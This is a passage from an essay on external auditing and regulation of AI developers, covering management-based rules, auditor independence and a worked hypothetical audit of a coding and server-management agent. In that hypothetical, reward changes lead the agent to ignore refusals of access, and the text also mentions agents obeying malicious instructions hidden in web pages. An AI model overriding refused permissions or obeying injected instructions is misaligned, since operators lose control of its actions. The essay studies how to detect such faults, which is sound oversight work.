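Coglianese and Lazer (2003), in *Management-Based Regulation*, offer a more general way to choose. A regulator can tell firms which technology to use, set limits on the results, or require firms to plan and manage their own safety. Limits on results work well when the regulator can measure results cheaply. Technology rules work when firms are alike and their methods change slowly. When neither is true, it may be best to make each firm analyse its own hazards, write a plan and keep records that inspectors can check.

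Chemical plants, for example, differ widely, and accidents are rare enough that a year without one is weak evidence that a plant is safe. US regulators therefore require companies to analyse what could go wrong in each process and write procedures to prevent it.

Regulators can also combine the approaches. US meat processors must identify and control the points where contamination could occur, and the Department of Agriculture also tests for *E. coli* and *Salmonella*. Coglianese and Lazer explain that the tests would not be enough alone, because inspectors take few samples and processors sometimes have to ship meat before the laboratory results arrive.

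An auditor can fairly easily measure how often an AI agent obeys malicious instructions hidden in a web page, so a regulator could set a limit on that. But no one can measure how often a model would help cause a disaster that has never happened, so the regulator has to rely more on checking how the company looks for such risks and responds to them. Rules that prescribed a training method would soon be out of date.

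But the early record of management rules for food is discouraging. The FDA visited fish processors about once a year, and in roughly half of its inspections the chosen production line was not running, so inspectors could only read the paperwork. Three years after the rules took effect, most processors' plans still did not comply. The Department of Agriculture had inspectors in every meat plant, but many lacked the expertise to judge the plans. Officials in its two largest inspection offices thought reviewing all the plans could take five more years.

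AI regulators have far fewer companies to inspect, so they should be able to afford frequent visits. Finding people who can judge the plans may be harder. Brundage and colleagues estimated in January 2026 that specialised safety-testing organisations probably employed only a few hundred people full-time on the most advanced AI.

### A staged audit of an AI agent

Suppose a developer is training an agent that writes code and manages customers' servers, and an outside auditor has to report on the agent before release.

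The audit starts before training, when the developer and the auditor agree which records the developer will keep, including reward designs, examples of what the graders saw, saved copies of the model, incident reports and approvals. As staff create each record, the developer sends the auditor a digest of it, which doesn't reveal the contents but lets the auditor check later that nobody has altered them. The developer and the auditor also choose the types of task for which the auditor will report separate results, and set a maximum failure rate of 1% for each. The auditor may add types later but can't drop any.

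During training, the auditor sends in a neutral expert, much like a special master in court, who signs a confidentiality agreement and reads sensitive records on the developer's premises. Brundage and colleagues point to a precedent in mergers, where a "clean team" sees confidential information but takes no part in decisions that the information could bias.

The expert randomly picks 60 changes to the rewards and graders. Staff had approved all 60, and no grader had read the agent's private reasoning. The auditor provisionally sets control risk at 0.5, so 230 clean tests of each type would be enough. But the expert also notices that the agent earns full credit for finishing a task even if it lacked permission for one of the steps. Nobody has broken a rule, but the auditor now knows to add a type of task in which the agent is refused access to something it needs.

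The auditor then runs 3,000 tests on its own computers or in a secure environment that the developer can't watch, so that the developer doesn't learn the questions. It mixes the records of these tests with records from an older model. Two graders read each record independently, without knowing which model produced it or what the developer thinks of it, much as the lawyer in the *Broiler Chicken* test labelled documents blind. The auditor also plants 50 records with known failures. The graders catch 45 of these, so they probably miss about one failure in ten.

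| Type of task | Tests | Failures found | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing code | 1,800 | 1 | 0.06% |
| Managing servers | 900 | 2 | 0.2% |
| Access refused | 300 | 9 | 3% |
| Total | 3,000 | 12 | 0.4% |

The overall rate is well under the 1% limit. But when the agent is refused access, it fails 3% of the time, with a 95% range of about 1.4% to 5.6%. The FDA similarly warns drug makers that averaging results from a clean room can hide contamination in one part of it. Without the expert's reading of the reward design, the auditor might have run very few tests where access was refused, or none.

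The two sides have agreed in advance what will lead to a deeper inspection:

- a failure rate clearly above the limit for any type of task
- one confirmed failure of the most serious kind, such as an attack on an outside system
- a missing or altered record
- a conflict in the evidence, for example if the developer's monitor flags less cheating while the graders find more.

The first of these has now happened, so the expert can read the training logs in detail and test the saved copies of the model. Copies saved before the sixth week of training rarely ignored a refusal, but later copies ignored refusals much more often. The logs show that staff raised the reward for finished tasks in the sixth week. The developer goes back to an earlier copy and trains the agent again with a different reward.

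The new agent needs new tests because the developer has seen where the old agent failed. The auditor also raises its estimate of control risk back to 1, because staff approved the change that caused the fault. It now requires 299 clean tests of the access-refused type, where 230 would have been enough before. The PCAOB likewise expects financial auditors to revise their view of a company's controls when a sample contains more errors than they planned for.

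Unlike the LinkedIn plaintiffs, this auditor receives the basic figures and a sample of the records in every case, and needs a reason only for the more intrusive steps.

The auditor's approval covers a particular version of the agent, with particular tools and safeguards. Brundage and colleagues want audit findings to lapse when something important changes. They propose yearly or half-yearly reviews of slow-moving matters such as governance, extra reviews after new releases or serious incidents, and automated monitoring of behaviour that can change daily.

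An audit like this one resembles the second of the four assurance levels that Brundage and colleagues describe. That level takes months and might cost $1 million or more. They put the first level at $300,000 to $600,000, though both figures are loose estimates. At the second level, an auditor can catch carelessness and selective reporting of test results, but probably not a training run that the company has deliberately hidden. They assign that task to the two highest levels, which were not yet feasible when they wrote.

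### What if the trigger comes too late?

Because some of the harm an AI system can do is permanent, a trigger that goes off after release may be no help.

Most of the audit's triggers should come before release, just as the FDA requires drug makers to prove their process before they sell a drug. A company's own staff may start using an AI agent months before release, so the first full set of tests should come before wide internal use. For a downloadable model, the auditor should complete every stage before the developer publishes the parameters.

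Some faults won't set off any trigger. An auditor can partly make up for this by fully inspecting a few releases at random. If one release in five gets a full inspection whatever its test results, a developer can't rely on staying under the limits to avoid scrutiny. This would catch some faults that the tests missed, though the other four in five releases would still depend on the triggers.

### Can a developer write its records for the auditor?

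A company has a reason to write its records differently if it knows an outsider will read them. Coglianese and Lazer observe that a company gains little by listing a hazard that inspectors are unlikely to find, especially if it would be expensive to fix. The company's expertise is most valuable for finding these hazards. Digests don't solve this problem, because they protect misleading records as well as honest ones.

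Auditors can make it harder for a developer to keep selective records by comparing them with evidence the developer produces for other reasons. The PCAOB points out that an auditor won't find unrecorded sales by sampling the recorded ones, but might find them by starting from shipping documents. An AI auditor could start from the developer's records of computer use. If they show three weeks of heavy use that matches no training run on the developer's list, the auditor can ask what it was for. Brundage and colleagues also suggest private channels for employees to report problems, with rewards for exposing concealment. They would have auditors assume the worst when a developer refuses access without a good reason.

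The auditor also has to look for deceit. *The Auditor’s Responsibility for Fraud Detection*, a statement from the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), warns that auditors who concentrate on the risk of honest error may overlook signs of fraud.

A harder problem is that honest staff may write less down. An engineer who expects an incident report to appear in an enforcement case may tell a colleague about the problem instead. Environmental regulators faced a similar difficulty, and Coglianese and Lazer note that governments tried to assure firms that their internal audit documents would generally not be used against them. AI regulators could protect prompt and candid incident reports in the same way, while punishing companies that hide or falsify them. A company might then sometimes escape a penalty for a fault it had recorded honestly, but that seems acceptable, since without the record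 the auditor might never learn of the fault.

### Who should pay the auditor?

An auditor that a company chooses and pays has a reason to keep that company happy, so Coglianese and Lazer expect private certifiers to be at least slightly more lenient than government inspectors. Even where the auditor's pay can't depend on the result, as in Illinois, the auditor may want next year's contract. AI auditors may also fear losing access to future models, as METR's careful choice of what to publish about the companies in its pilot suggests.

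Other professions limit how much of an auditor's income can come from one client, often to 10% or 15%. Brundage and colleagues doubt that AI auditors could easily meet such a limit, because there are few leading developers. They would bar a lead auditor from owning shares directly in the company under audit, and require a waiting period before people move between auditors and developers. The waiting period could exclude many of the people who know most about how companies train large models. As a compromise, recent employees could do narrow technical work under a lead auditor with no such ties.

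A more thorough remedy is to change who pays. Brundage and colleagues list insurers, large customers, a regulator-run fund and an industry-wide levy as possible funding sources. Insurers have good reason to want accurate findings, because they lose money if they underestimate a risk. But an insurer's losses normally stop at the policy limit, so it has less reason to care about the largest disasters, where audits are most needed.

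If a levy also paid for a public body to assign the auditors, the developer would still bear the cost but couldn't reward a lenient auditor with more work. The public body could face political pressure or assign people who lack the right skills. Brundage and colleagues recommend no particular model and say there is little evidence on how well any of the alternatives work. Regulators could gather evidence by assigning auditors to some developers, letting others choose their own, and having a second team repeat a sample of the audits from each group.
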